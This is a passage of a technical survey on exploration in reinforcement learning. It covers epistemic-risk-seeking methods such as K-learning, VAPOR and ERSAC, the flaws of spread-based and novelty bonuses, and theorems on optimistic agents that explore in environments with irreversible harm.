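The agent's appetite for epistemic risk grows about sixtyfold between the first row and the last. The bonus on the well-known arm still disappears, because the uncertainty there shrinks faster than the appetite grows. On a neglected arm the uncertainty stays the same, so the bonus keeps rising until the agent pulls it again. UCB1's bonus for a neglected arm also rises, but by less. For an arm with ten pulls, it goes from 0.96 to 1.66 over the same period.

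For this bandit, O'Donoghue's bound on regret is 2σ√(TA log A(1 + log T)) after T pulls. This averages at most 0.075 per pull over the first 10,000 pulls and 0.009 per pull over the first million. In problems with many steps, the bound grows as L^{3/2}√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and T is the total number of steps. This bound matches the best one known for Thompson sampling and is within a factor of √L of the theoretical lower bound.

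The bound is on Bayes regret, which averages over the worlds the agent considers possible at the start. It holds if the agent's initial beliefs are right on average, mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and beliefs about different states and actions are independent. According to O'Donoghue, wrong initial beliefs multiply the regret by some factor, but the average loss per step still goes to zero, provided those beliefs did not rule out the truth.

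The agent can also set τ before each run to the value that minimizes its optimistic estimate. For the familiar and unfamiliar options above, that value is about 0.27. The agent then picks the unfamiliar option 59% of the time, and its optimistic estimate is 0.84. Even this minimum is higher than the 0.68 an agent would expect if it could learn both true averages before choosing.

These results qualify the finding by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis that risk-seeking about epistemic uncertainty led to over-exploration. Their agents used a fixed setting, as did the exponential index that performed badly in Piray's tests. K-learning, like UCB1, uses risk-seeking only as a means of learning, and the same utility can produce good expected reward if the temperature is matched to the amount of data.

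### What plain soft Q-learning leaves out

Soft Q-learning is K-learning with a fixed temperature and no exploration bonus. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that omitting the bonus is a basic flaw in the family of methods that Levine describes. Those methods calculate each action's probability of "optimality" from average rewards and ignore how sure the agent is of those averages.

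One example is a bandit with N arms. One arm always pays 1. Another pays either 2 on every pull or −2 on every pull, with equal probability, and a single pull reveals which. All the others pay slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The best plan is to try the unknown arm at once. If it pays −2, the agent gets 3 less than it would have from the arm that pays 1, and if it pays 2, the agent loses nothing, so the expected regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 2 and K-learning at most 2.2, however many arms there are.

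Soft Q-learning values the unknown arm at its average, which is 0. With 100 arms, it picks that arm about once in 270 pulls at τ = 1 and about once in two million at τ = 0.1. If the arm really pays 2, the agent loses about 1 on every pull until it finds out. At τ = 0.1, K-learning gives the arm a certainty equivalent of 1.93 and picks it 99% of the time. Soft Q-learning does best by choosing completely at random, but even then its regret grows in proportion to N.

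O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why K-learning cannot ignore such an arm. K-learning's optimistic value is at least the true expected value plus τ times the KL divergence from the probabilities that each action is best to the agent's policy. This divergence would be infinite if the agent never took an action that might be best, so the agent must give every such action some probability for the optimistic value to be finite.

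DeepSea tests the same difficulty over many steps. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an L × L grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. The only substantial reward, worth 1 on average, is in the bottom-right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. Each move right carries a small penalty. If the agent moves at random, the number of runs it needs to reach the reward doubles with every extra row.

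In O'Donoghue's 2021 experiments, a grid counted as solved once the agent had found the reward in a tenth of its runs so far. Within 100,000 runs, ε-greedy solved grids of up to 6 rows and soft Q-learning grids of up to 14. K-learning and Thompson sampling learned fastest and solved grids with 50 rows. On a 50-row grid, soft Q-learning had not got halfway across after 1,000 runs. K-learning had not yet found the reward after 300 runs, but it already assigned a high value to the unvisited corner, and by 1,000 runs it was collecting the reward consistently.

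The comparison isolates deep exploration, and it suits optimism unusually well because the unvisited corner happens to hold the prize and an agent that guesses wrong loses one run and starts again. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that soft methods can do extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty, and that they are easier to combine with large neural networks.

### Exploring consistently

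In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) ask what the probability that an action is "optimal" should mean when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. They consider a chain of L states whose last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. At each earlier state, the agent can continue, with a tiny penalty, or leave with zero reward. In every state, continuing has a 50% chance of being the best action. An agent that uses this probability to choose separately at each state continues only half the time, so it needs on the order of 2^L runs to reach the end.

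This is a mistake because continuing for a few steps and then leaving is never the best plan. If continuing is right in the first state, it is right in all of them. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the probability that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. An agent that follows these probabilities flips one coin at the start and reaches the end in two runs on average. Thompson sampling does the same, since it draws one possible world and acts on it for the whole run.

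These probabilities are usually impossible to compute, so the paper approximates them with an algorithm called VAPOR. If you learned only that an action was part of the best plan, you would raise your estimate of its reward, and you would raise it more if you had been unsure of the reward or had thought the action unlikely to be best. For normally distributed beliefs, Tarbouriech and colleagues show that the raised estimate is at most

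r̄ + σ²/2τ − τ log λ

for any positive τ, where λ is the probability that the best policy visits the state and takes the action, and σ is the agent's uncertainty about the reward. VAPOR picks the τ that makes this smallest, separately for each state and action, and then finds the λ that maximises the total. K-learning is nearly the special case in which every τ has to be equal.

VAPOR uses a temperature of about 0.05 for the familiar option and 0.31 for the unfamiliar one. It picks the unfamiliar option 43% of the time, while the chance that this option is better is 31%. Its optimistic estimate is 0.77, compared with K-learning's 0.84. Much of K-learning's extra optimism here comes from using the same temperature for things the agent knows well and things it doesn't. VAPOR has a regret bound of the same order as K-learning's, and on the chain it goes straight to the end in the first run.

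### A game between the policy and the temperature

K-learning as described so far needs a table of all states and a model of the world. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, turns it into an actor-critic method for neural networks, called ERSAC. It treats learning as a game between two players with opposite aims. For each step of a run, the score is

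reward + σ²/2τ + τ × entropy of the policy

where σ is the agent's uncertainty about the state and action. One player chooses the policy and maximises the total score, while the other chooses τ and minimises it. A high τ makes the entropy bonus expensive for the second player, and a low τ makes the uncertainty bonus expensive. The two balance when τ² equals the average of σ² divided by twice the average entropy. As the agent learns and σ falls, τ falls with it, so no one has to write a schedule.

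O'Donoghue splits a bound on the regret into two parts: the distance between the current policy and the best optimistic policy, and the amount of optimism. The policy player reduces the first part and the temperature player reduces the second, so both reduce the bound even though they compete over the score. The proof assumes that the players solve the game exactly, but ERSAC only takes small steps towards a solution, and no regret guarantee is known for it.

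ERSAC measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten small networks that predict the reward. O'Donoghue gave the ordinary actor-critic the same prediction task but did not use the disagreement, so that the extra training alone could not explain a difference. The results on DeepSea, with a limit of 100,000 runs, were as follows.

| Method | Approximate depth solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic | 14 |
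| Actor-critic with a fixed multiple of σ added to the reward | 50 |
| Bootstrapped DQN, an approximation to Thompson sampling | 50 |
| ERSAC | 100, the deepest in this test |

The number of runs ERSAC needed grew roughly with the square of the depth. At a depth of 250, where a random agent would need about 10^75 runs, 99 of 100 copies of ERSAC reached the goal within a million runs. One fixed value of τ did as well as the learned one, but small departures from that value made the agent fail much more often.

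On 57 Atari video games, ERSAC reached a comparable actor-critic's best median score with about 1.8 times less play. Of seven games known for difficult exploration, it did better on four, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Tarbouriech and colleagues tested a simplified VAPOR on the same 57 games. It needed about half as much play as an actor-critic without an entropy bonus, and about two-thirds as much as one with a fixed bonus. These gains are useful but far smaller than those on DeepSea, as one would expect if most of the games do not require a single long sequence of moves to reach a reward.

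These methods depend on the estimate of σ, and neural networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. When ERSAC learned from stored as well as new experience, it counted old data as new evidence, and its uncertainty estimates became too small. O'Donoghue corrected this by adding random noise to the stored rewards. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) identifies further problems in methods of this kind. The estimated uncertainty can vanish in regions the agent has never visited. The random functions used to keep the networks' predictions different can distort the estimated reward. Because the target of exploration keeps changing, the networks can also lose their ability to adapt, and the agent then stops reaching new states. The paper's algorithm, DEVOTE, fixes each problem separately and reaches more new states than the methods it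 is compared with. It also trains two policies, one that maximises the optimistic value and collects the data, and another that maximises only the expected reward.

The complaint about soft Q-learning also applies to language models. A policy trained with a KL penalty implicitly contains an estimate of the reward. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) shows that GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, amounts to fitting a single such estimate without representing uncertainty about it. POETS instead trains a group of policies on differently weighted data and picks one at random for each response, which approximates Thompson sampling. The policies share most of their weights, so a group of 16 takes only 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one.

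### The same utility with the opposite sign

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use the same formula with either sign of τ, so it can describe an agent that avoids epistemic risk as well as one that seeks it. At τ = −0.2, the familiar option above is worth 0.59 and the unfamiliar one 0, so the agent takes the familiar option. They motivate this caution with self-driving cars, whose environment is nearly deterministic and where most of the danger comes from what the system doesn't know.

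In the grid world, cautious agents behaved almost exactly like risk-neutral ones. In a test of several cautious settings on pricing financial options, the agent was overly cautious at τ = −1,000 but behaved much like an ordinary one at τ = −100 and τ = −10. Under the formula, the agent should be closest to risk-neutral at τ = −1,000, so the experiment is weak evidence about how τ affects behaviour.

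Eriksson and Dimitrakakis note that all these agents come to agree once their beliefs settle on the true world, but the hot-stove effect may prevent a cautious agent's beliefs from ever doing so. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds an agent that is averse to uncertainty about its model, and its regret analysis relies on an added exploration bonus. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) object in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* that such a bonus is largest at the start, when caution is most valuable, and can cancel that caution.

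Song and colleagues' own agent first averages over chance within each world it considers possible, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do, and then takes a chosen quantile of the results across worlds. At the 10% quantile, the familiar option is worth 0.54 and the unfamiliar one −0.11. The unfamiliar option is worth more only above the 72% quantile. The agent starts with low quantiles and moves to higher ones as data accumulate, especially for actions it has seldom tried. The effect of any quantile on its values shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. Song and colleagues prove that the agent's Bayes regret grows roughly with the square root of time, as K-learning's does. An agent can therefore start out averse to the unknown and still learn efficiently, provided the aversion fades before it stops the agent from gathering data.

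## Exploration bonuses that reward noise and danger

K-learning's bonus fades because it depends on the agent's uncertainty about average rewards and about where its actions lead. Large neural networks give no direct measure of that uncertainty, so many systems use a substitute that is easier to compute, such as the spread of returns or prediction error. Some of these substitutes stay high after the agent has learned all it can, and others are highest where the agent is most likely to die.

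### Why spread is a poor measure of ignorance

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of each action's return, often as a list of quantiles, whereas ordinary Q-learning estimates only the average. The agent learns each quantile by small corrections. Its estimate of the 90% quantile rises by 0.9 of a step when a return exceeds it and drops by 0.1 of a step when a return falls short, so the estimate settles where nine returns in ten fall below it.

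The spread of an option's estimated quantiles is an unreliable exploration bonus. It partly reflects errors in the early estimates, but it can also grow as the agent learns. Suppose the quantiles for every option start out evenly spaced between 0 and 10, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9. If an option always pays 6, all its quantiles move to 6 and the standard deviation falls to zero. If an option is a coin flip for 10 or nothing, half its quantiles move to 0 and half to 10, so the standard deviation rises to 5 even though the agent now knows the option well.

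The table shows the value an agent assigns to the flip if it adds half a standard deviation to the mean. The middle column uses the standard deviation of the returns, and the last column uses the standard error of the estimated mean, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries.

| Times tried | Value with half the spread | Value with half the error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
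| 4 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 7.50 | 5.25 |
| 10,000 | 7.50 | 5.03 |

Under the second rule the agent soon prefers the sure 6, but under the first it keeps taking the flip forever and loses 1 on average each time, so it is risk-seeking about chance. *ADDQ* (2025) describes the same mixture in a bandit, where the variance that a distributional agent learns reflects chance plus a contribution from ignorance that shrinks as samples accumulate.

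### A bonus that fades on a schedule

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, demonstrated the problem with a ten-arm bandit. They drew the arms' average rewards from a standard normal distribution, then gave the best arm's rewards a standard deviation of 1 and the other nine arms' rewards a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten such averages is typically about 1.54 and the second best about 1.00, so a bonus of more than about 0.13 times each arm's standard deviation makes the second-best arm look better. The agent with a fixed bonus kept favouring the noisy arms.

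Mavrin and colleagues' solution is to multiply the spread by c√(log t/t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. This agent did much better on the bandit. They also measure the spread only over the upper half of the quantiles, since optimism concerns how well an option might turn out. A rare large prize therefore produces a large bonus, while a rare large loss produces almost none.

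The schedule depends on the total number of steps, not on how often the agent has tried each action. It therefore shrinks the bonus for what the agent hasn't yet learned along with the bonus for randomness in outcomes. Unlike in UCB1, the bonus for an action that the agent overlooked early on keeps shrinking.

Mavrin and colleagues report an average gain of 483% in cumulative reward across 49 Atari games over QR-DQN, a standard distributional algorithm that explores with ε-greedy. Performance on the game *Venture* fell sharply when a constant multiplier replaced the decaying one. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pitfall of Optimism* that the gain on *Venture* was 22,700%, which accounts for 463 of the 483 percentage points in the average. The average gain on the other 48 games was about 20%.

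Mavrin and colleagues also trained a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it lost 1 point for each collision or other infraction and earned a little for progress. Their agent reached near-optimal safety rewards twice as fast as QR-DQN. They then ran the trained network for 1,000 drives choosing the action with the highest mean return, and for another 1,000 choosing the action with the highest 10% quantile, a more cautious rule. The cautious car drove 4.55 km between incursions into the opposite lane, compared with 1.35 km under the mean rule, and 52 km between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 16 km. It hit other cars about twice as often, but with less than half the impact. Knowing the spread of returns evidently helps a careful driver, and the problem comes from adding that spread to an option's value.

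### Randomising the attitude to risk

Cho and colleagues argue that a decaying bonus still pushes the agent in one direction for too long, which they call a one-sided tendency on risk. They test this on a short chain of states with a reward at each end. The left end gives about 10, while the right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal odds, for an average of 9. An agent using Mavrin and colleagues' bonus learned the right end's distribution accurately but visited the left end too rarely to learn its value.

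Cho and colleagues then varied the noise at the right end while keeping its average at 9. The table shows how often each agent took the correct action over all of training.

| Payoffs at the noisy end | QR-DQN | Decaying spread bonus | Same bonus with a random sign | PQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 12,293 | 9,997 | 14,344 | 14,546 |
| 5 or 13 | 12,108 | 9,251 | 15,507 | 15,142 |
| 3 or 15 | 11,419 | 6,964 | 14,034 | 13,859 |
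| 1 or 17 | 11,619 | 7,257 | 13,404 | 14,354 |

The agent with the decaying bonus did worse than plain ε-greedy at every noise level, and generally did worse as the noise grew. Cho and colleagues blame the schedule for ending exploration too early. The agent began to try other actions at around step 20,000, when it was already mostly exploiting what it knew. The bonus may also have decayed too slowly. With c = 50, even if the agent had learned both distributions correctly by step 20,000, the noisy end would still receive an extra bonus about four times the gap between the two averages. This extra bonus would exceed the gap until about step 500,000.

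The fourth column shows a simple remedy, which is to multiply the bonus by a random number from a standard normal distribution. This turns the bonus into a penalty half the time, so a noisy option looks too good about as often as it looks too bad. In the full version, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), the agent draws random weights for the quantiles each time it selects an action and picks the action with the best weighted average. It updates its estimates from the unweighted returns, and the weights become more equal as training proceeds. Cho and colleagues prove that if the distortions from unequal weights shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, the average values converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy.

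On the game *Pong*, versions of PQR that always leaned towards optimism learned quickly at first but stalled below the maximum score, which standard PQR reached. Across 55 Atari games, PQR's mean score was 1,121% of the human level, against 559% for QR-DQN. That comparison has the same weakness as the one Cho and colleagues criticise, because *Video Pinball* and *Berzerk* together account for the whole difference in the means in their table of raw scores. PQR scored higher on 39 of the games, but its median was only 124%, against 118% for QR-DQN. The gap in medians was larger, 123% against 93%, in a version of the benchmark that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, where a method that avoids a bias towards noise should help most.

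The preference for noisy arms comes from using total spread as the measure of uncertainty. Optimism alone does not cause it, despite the title *Pitfall of Optimism*, since UCB1 is just as optimistic and does not favour noisy arms. PQR keeps that measure but prevents it from always biasing action choices in the same direction.

### Optimism about ignorance, caution about noise

Another approach estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately and gives them different roles. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a way to do this with an ensemble of distributional agents. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance between the members' estimates of each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the distribution formed by averaging the members' quantile estimates. The two add up to the total variance.

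Suppose an ensemble has two members that each predict two quantiles. For the fair coin, both members predict 0 and 10. They agree, so the epistemic part is 0, and the aleatoric part is 25. For the trick coin, which has either two heads or two tails, one member predicts 0 and 0 and the other predicts 10 and 10. The epistemic part is then 25, and the aleatoric part is 0 because the members' average is 5 for both quantiles. A bonus for total spread would be the same for both coins.

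If an agent adds its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to get an exploration bonus, the bonus again rewards noise. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) states that this sum leads to excessive risk-taking. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training, so aleatoric uncertainty makes up a growing share of the sum. A familiar option with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 and an aleatoric one of 5 would get a bonus of 5.1, while an unfamiliar option with an epistemic standard deviation of 1 and no aleatoric uncertainty would get a bonus of 1.

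Malekzadeh and colleagues' experiments support this claim only indirectly. They compared their agent with three others on two Atari games with rare rewards and on a simulated highway, with ten runs each. The other agents used a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, Mavrin and colleagues' bonus, and a weighted sum of both uncertainties. Malekzadeh and colleagues' agent earned the most reward in all three environments, but they report only reward curves and no direct measure of risk-taking such as crashes. Their agent is also risk-averse, because it subtracts the variance of the return from its mean. This could explain its advantage on the highway, where unsafe driving is penalised, so the result does not show that the weighted sum harmed the agent that used it. The agent with the purely epistemic bonus also did badly on the highway, which suggests that ignoring noise can hurt performance even when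 noise is not rewarded.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, reward ignorance and penalise noise. For each action they form an optimistic estimate of the mean, β epistemic standard deviations above the agent's best estimate, and a pessimistic one, β below it. They then ask how likely a return is to fall below the optimistic value if the pessimistic mean is correct. With normal distributions, and taking the optimistic mean as the value to beat, this probability is

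Φ(2β × epistemic standard deviation / aleatoric standard deviation)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At β = 1, an action with both standard deviations equal to 1 scores 0.98. If the noise rises to 5, the score drops to 0.66. Two actions with the same noise rank by how little the agent knows about them. The method moves the centre of the current policy a short way in a direction that should raise the score, so exploration stays close to what the agent already does.

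The first test, GridChaos, is a square area with more noise in some quarters than in others and a reward of 100 for reaching a goal in one corner. The baselines are DSAC, a distributional version of SAC with no directed exploration, and DOAC, which is optimistic where data is scarce and takes no account of noise. The table shows the average return over five runs, so one more run reaching the goal raises the average by about 20.

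| Noise setting | DSAC | DOAC | OVD-Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 3.0 | 59.3 |
| No noise | 0.0 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Strong noise around the goal | 0.0 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| Weaker noise around the goal | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

OVD-Explorer did best in all six settings of the main test, two of which are in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that DOAC gets trapped in the noisy area because its epistemic uncertainty is higher there. When they put the noise around the goal instead, OVD-Explorer's advantage over DOAC mostly disappeared in the two settings shown. A version of OVD-Explorer that used the best estimate of the mean instead of the pessimistic one scored 40 and 60 in those settings, so too much caution can keep an agent away from a goal it can reach only through noise.

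They also tested ten simulated robot tasks, five of them with added noise. DOAC did worse than DSAC on four of the five noisy tasks. The better version of OVD-Explorer beat DSAC by an average of about 4% on the noisy tasks and about 15% on the standard ones, so much of its benefit seems to come from directed exploration in general rather than from avoiding noise.

Later work still uses the epistemic part alone as the bonus. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) trains an agent to run an electricity network. At each step the agent compares several small variations on its preferred action and picks the one with the highest mean return plus a multiple of the epistemic uncertainty. The multiple adjusts so that the bonus makes up a target share of the total, and that share falls during training. If the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is right, a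 familiar action gets no extra bonus for being noisy, but Young's doubts about ensemble disagreement as a measure of ignorance apply here too.

### The noisy television

Other bonuses reward novelty directly. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must get past deadly obstacles and often goes hundreds of steps between rewards, so an agent needs some other reason to explore. Counting visits is impractical because the agent rarely sees the same screen twice. Many designers therefore reward the agent for prediction errors, reasoning that a network predicts familiar things better than unfamiliar ones.

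In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong. The network may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the network may lack necessary information or capacity, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only the first is a reason to explore. If the task is to predict the next screen, random outcomes produce the noisy-television problem. An agent watching static on a television can never predict the next image, so it earns a bonus for as long as it keeps watching. A coin that the agent can toss repeatedly has the same effect. *Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* (2025) calls such states "stochastic traps".

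Randomness in the game itself can cause the same problem as the television. Burda and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that sometimes repeats the agent's last action. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that earned a bonus for failing to predict the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the error never went away. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus.

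Random network distillation (RND) changes the prediction task. One network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has visited, and the bonus is its squared error. The correct answer depends only on the current screen, so chance in the game cannot make it unpredictable. The RND agent scored 8,152 on average, above the human average of 4,753. Fresh static would still produce screens the second network had never seen, so RND's protection against static depends on how well that network generalises from one screen of it to another.

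The noisy-television problem and the problem with the spread bonus both arise from treating randomness as if it were ignorance. A better estimate of epistemic uncertainty would correct both.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues describe another habit of the RND agent under the heading "Dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in the game *Pitfall!*.

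Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. Suppose a visit to a safe room lasts 100 frames, but an encounter with an enemy skull lasts only 2 because the agent either escapes or dies. After 50 of each, the agent has seen 5,000 frames of the room and 100 of the skull. If the bonus is one over the square root of the count, it is still about seven times as large per frame for the skull as for the room. The bonus peaks they label in one run fit this account, since they include eight narrow escapes from an enemy and four lost lives.

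Each jump over the skull makes the next one less novel, so rarity alone does not fully explain the habit. How the agent treats a lost game probably matters too. Burda and colleagues let the expected future bonus continue past "game over", because an agent whose future bonus ended there might be too cautious to explore. Suppose an agent expects a future bonus of 10 if it stays safe, and 15 if it reaches a secret room by a jump that succeeds 30% of the time. If death ended the bonus, the jump would be worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and the agent would refuse it. If death only means replaying the start of the game, which lowers the future bonus from 10 to 9, the jump is worth 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 9 = 10.8, and the agent takes it. With no reward from the game itself, agents whose bonus continued past death explored more rooms, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

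Ordinary game reward still stops at "game over" in their system, so dying forfeits future points while the agent expects to score more. Once it has collected the points it can get reliably, it has little left to lose, which would explain why the dancing starts then. This also means that the agent need not prefer risk, since in the example it maximises its expected bonus and loses little by dying.

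Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would not stop the agent from seeking out moments close to the skull. It has little experience of them, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would favour them. Optimism causes the problem by treating scarce data as a reason to go somewhere, even when the data are scarce because few visits end well. RND makes this worse by rewarding unfamiliar screens whether or not they could improve the agent's score, whereas UCB1's bonus covers uncertainty about the reward itself.

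Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the RND error to set the agent's attitude to risk at each step, based on how familiar the situation was. In simulated walking and running tasks, this reduced the failure rate by up to a factor of seven compared with agents that ignored risk or had a fixed attitude to it.

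## General agents that must try everything, in worlds with irreversible harm

Losing a game of *Montezuma's Revenge* does the agent little harm, because it can start a new one. The usual defence of optimism assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes in this way. The bonus fades as the agent learns, so the reward it gives up stays small compared with the reward it collects. In the earlier two-armed example, UCB1 pulls the inferior arm about 2,500 times in the first million pulls and loses only about 250 in reward. If each pull of that arm also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 2,500 such pulls would be about 8%, and it couldn't learn from the accident that destroyed it.

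No way of exploring removes this problem completely. Suppose one action leads to the highest reward forever and another to the lowest reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. Whatever it does, in some possible world it chose wrongly and its regret grows in proportion to time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) therefore needs a recoverability assumption to prove that average regret falls to zero. The assumption is that an agent that has acted badly for a long time can still switch to the best policy and regain almost all the value. Theorists who drop it have to settle for a weaker standard, that the agent eventually acts as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

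### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, design optimistic agents for such worlds. The environment may respond to the agent's whole history, may never return to the same state, and does not restart. In the simplest version, the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments, and the true one is on the list. It finds the environment and policy that together promise the most reward:

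max over π, max over ν of V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, given the history so far. The agent follows that policy until an observation contradicts the environment it is assuming. It then deletes every contradicted environment and chooses again.

The argument for this rule resembles the one for UCB1. If no observation ever contradicts the chosen environment, the agent receives the reward predicted for that environment, which is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true one. If an observation does contradict it, the agent removes it from the list, which can happen only a finite number of times. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent acts optimally from some point on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 environments, their bound implies that the agent's value falls short of the best available by more than 1% of the maximum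 on at most about 4,600 steps.

The bound grows with the length of the list, which can be enormous. Sunehag and Hutter reduce the bound by building environments out of separate laws that the agent can test one at a time. Twenty unknown yes-or-no features give about a million environments but only 40 laws. When the environments involve chance, the agent drops those that give its history a much lower probability than the best-fitting one, at a small risk of dropping the true one.

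In the terms used for exponential utility, the optimist is an extreme case of an agent that seeks epistemic risk. It values a policy by its average return in the most favourable world, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's formula would if the temperature τ of the exponential weighting were just above zero. Sunehag and Hutter give an example in which each option's return is known only to lie in a range. The optimist prefers an option between 0.2 and 0.85 to one between 0.7 and 0.8, although its average return is 0.225 lower if returns are uniformly distributed over each range. The optimist ignores an option between 0 and 0.3 because even its best case is too poor, whereas an agent that explores simply to reduce uncertainty might still try it.

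AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, can stop exploring too early. Sunehag and Hutter propose optimism as a partial remedy in *Optimistic AIXI*. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two levers. One gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts giving reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second lever at the first step is worth 0.59 on average, so an expected-reward agent explores. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries that lever again, even if it starts giving reward at step 200.

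An optimist that considered all these possibilities at once would make the opposite mistake. After every failure, it could still believe that the lever will start giving reward at the next step, so it would keep pulling forever and might never get any reward. Sunehag and Hutter avoid this by adding hypotheses slowly enough that the fraction of time the agent spends making errors tends to zero. Their proof covers deterministic environments and an agent that maximises only the next reward. Such an agent may keep returning to the second lever, but more and more rarely.

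### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two versions of asymptotic optimality in 2011. Let V*(h) be the best value any policy could achieve after history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. Both are discounted averages of rewards between 0 and 1, so they lie in the same range. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average of that gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. A bandit agent that pulls the worse arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is weakly but not strongly optimal.

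Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position. An agent trapped in an inescapable pit has a gap of zero, since no policy would do better there. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent that can destroy itself can make all its later behaviour optimal by doing so. They therefore want any guarantee of this kind to come with a separate requirement that the agent act rationally, though they add that nothing can rule out disaster in a fully general world.

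### The incapacitation theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that the standard leads to disaster if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, no way of acting has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward any number of times, but it can't reach a position from which nearly maximal rewards continue for as long as it cares about.

An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem states that if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

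The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose that a situation keeps recurring and that the agent only ever carries out some plan there ten times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eleventh attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, however, it could get a value of 1 each time the situation recurs, and its own value stays below 1. The gap between the two does not go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality because the second environment is also computable. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.

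If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that it has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. At ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after a thousand attempts and about 0.005% after ten thousand.

The theorem covers every event, including the agent's own destruction, so nobody has to define destruction in advance. It implies that the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which no recurring opportunity gives it even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They admit that the word would not suit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to do so. Similarly, a psychiatric hospital that wants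 to make self-harm impossible has to take away even pens.

The word may be too strong in some cases, since someone could also make a hazard inaccessible by fencing it off. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that parents arrange their children's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable. The theorem also gives no time by which the disaster must happen, so it may come later than anyone cares about. But the theorem does refute the idea that exploration becomes safe because it becomes less frequent. If an agent tries something dangerous at step t with probability 1/t, independently each time, the rate falls to zero but the number of attempts is still infinite. With probability 1/t², the expected number of attempts is only about 1.6, so the agent may well survive, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

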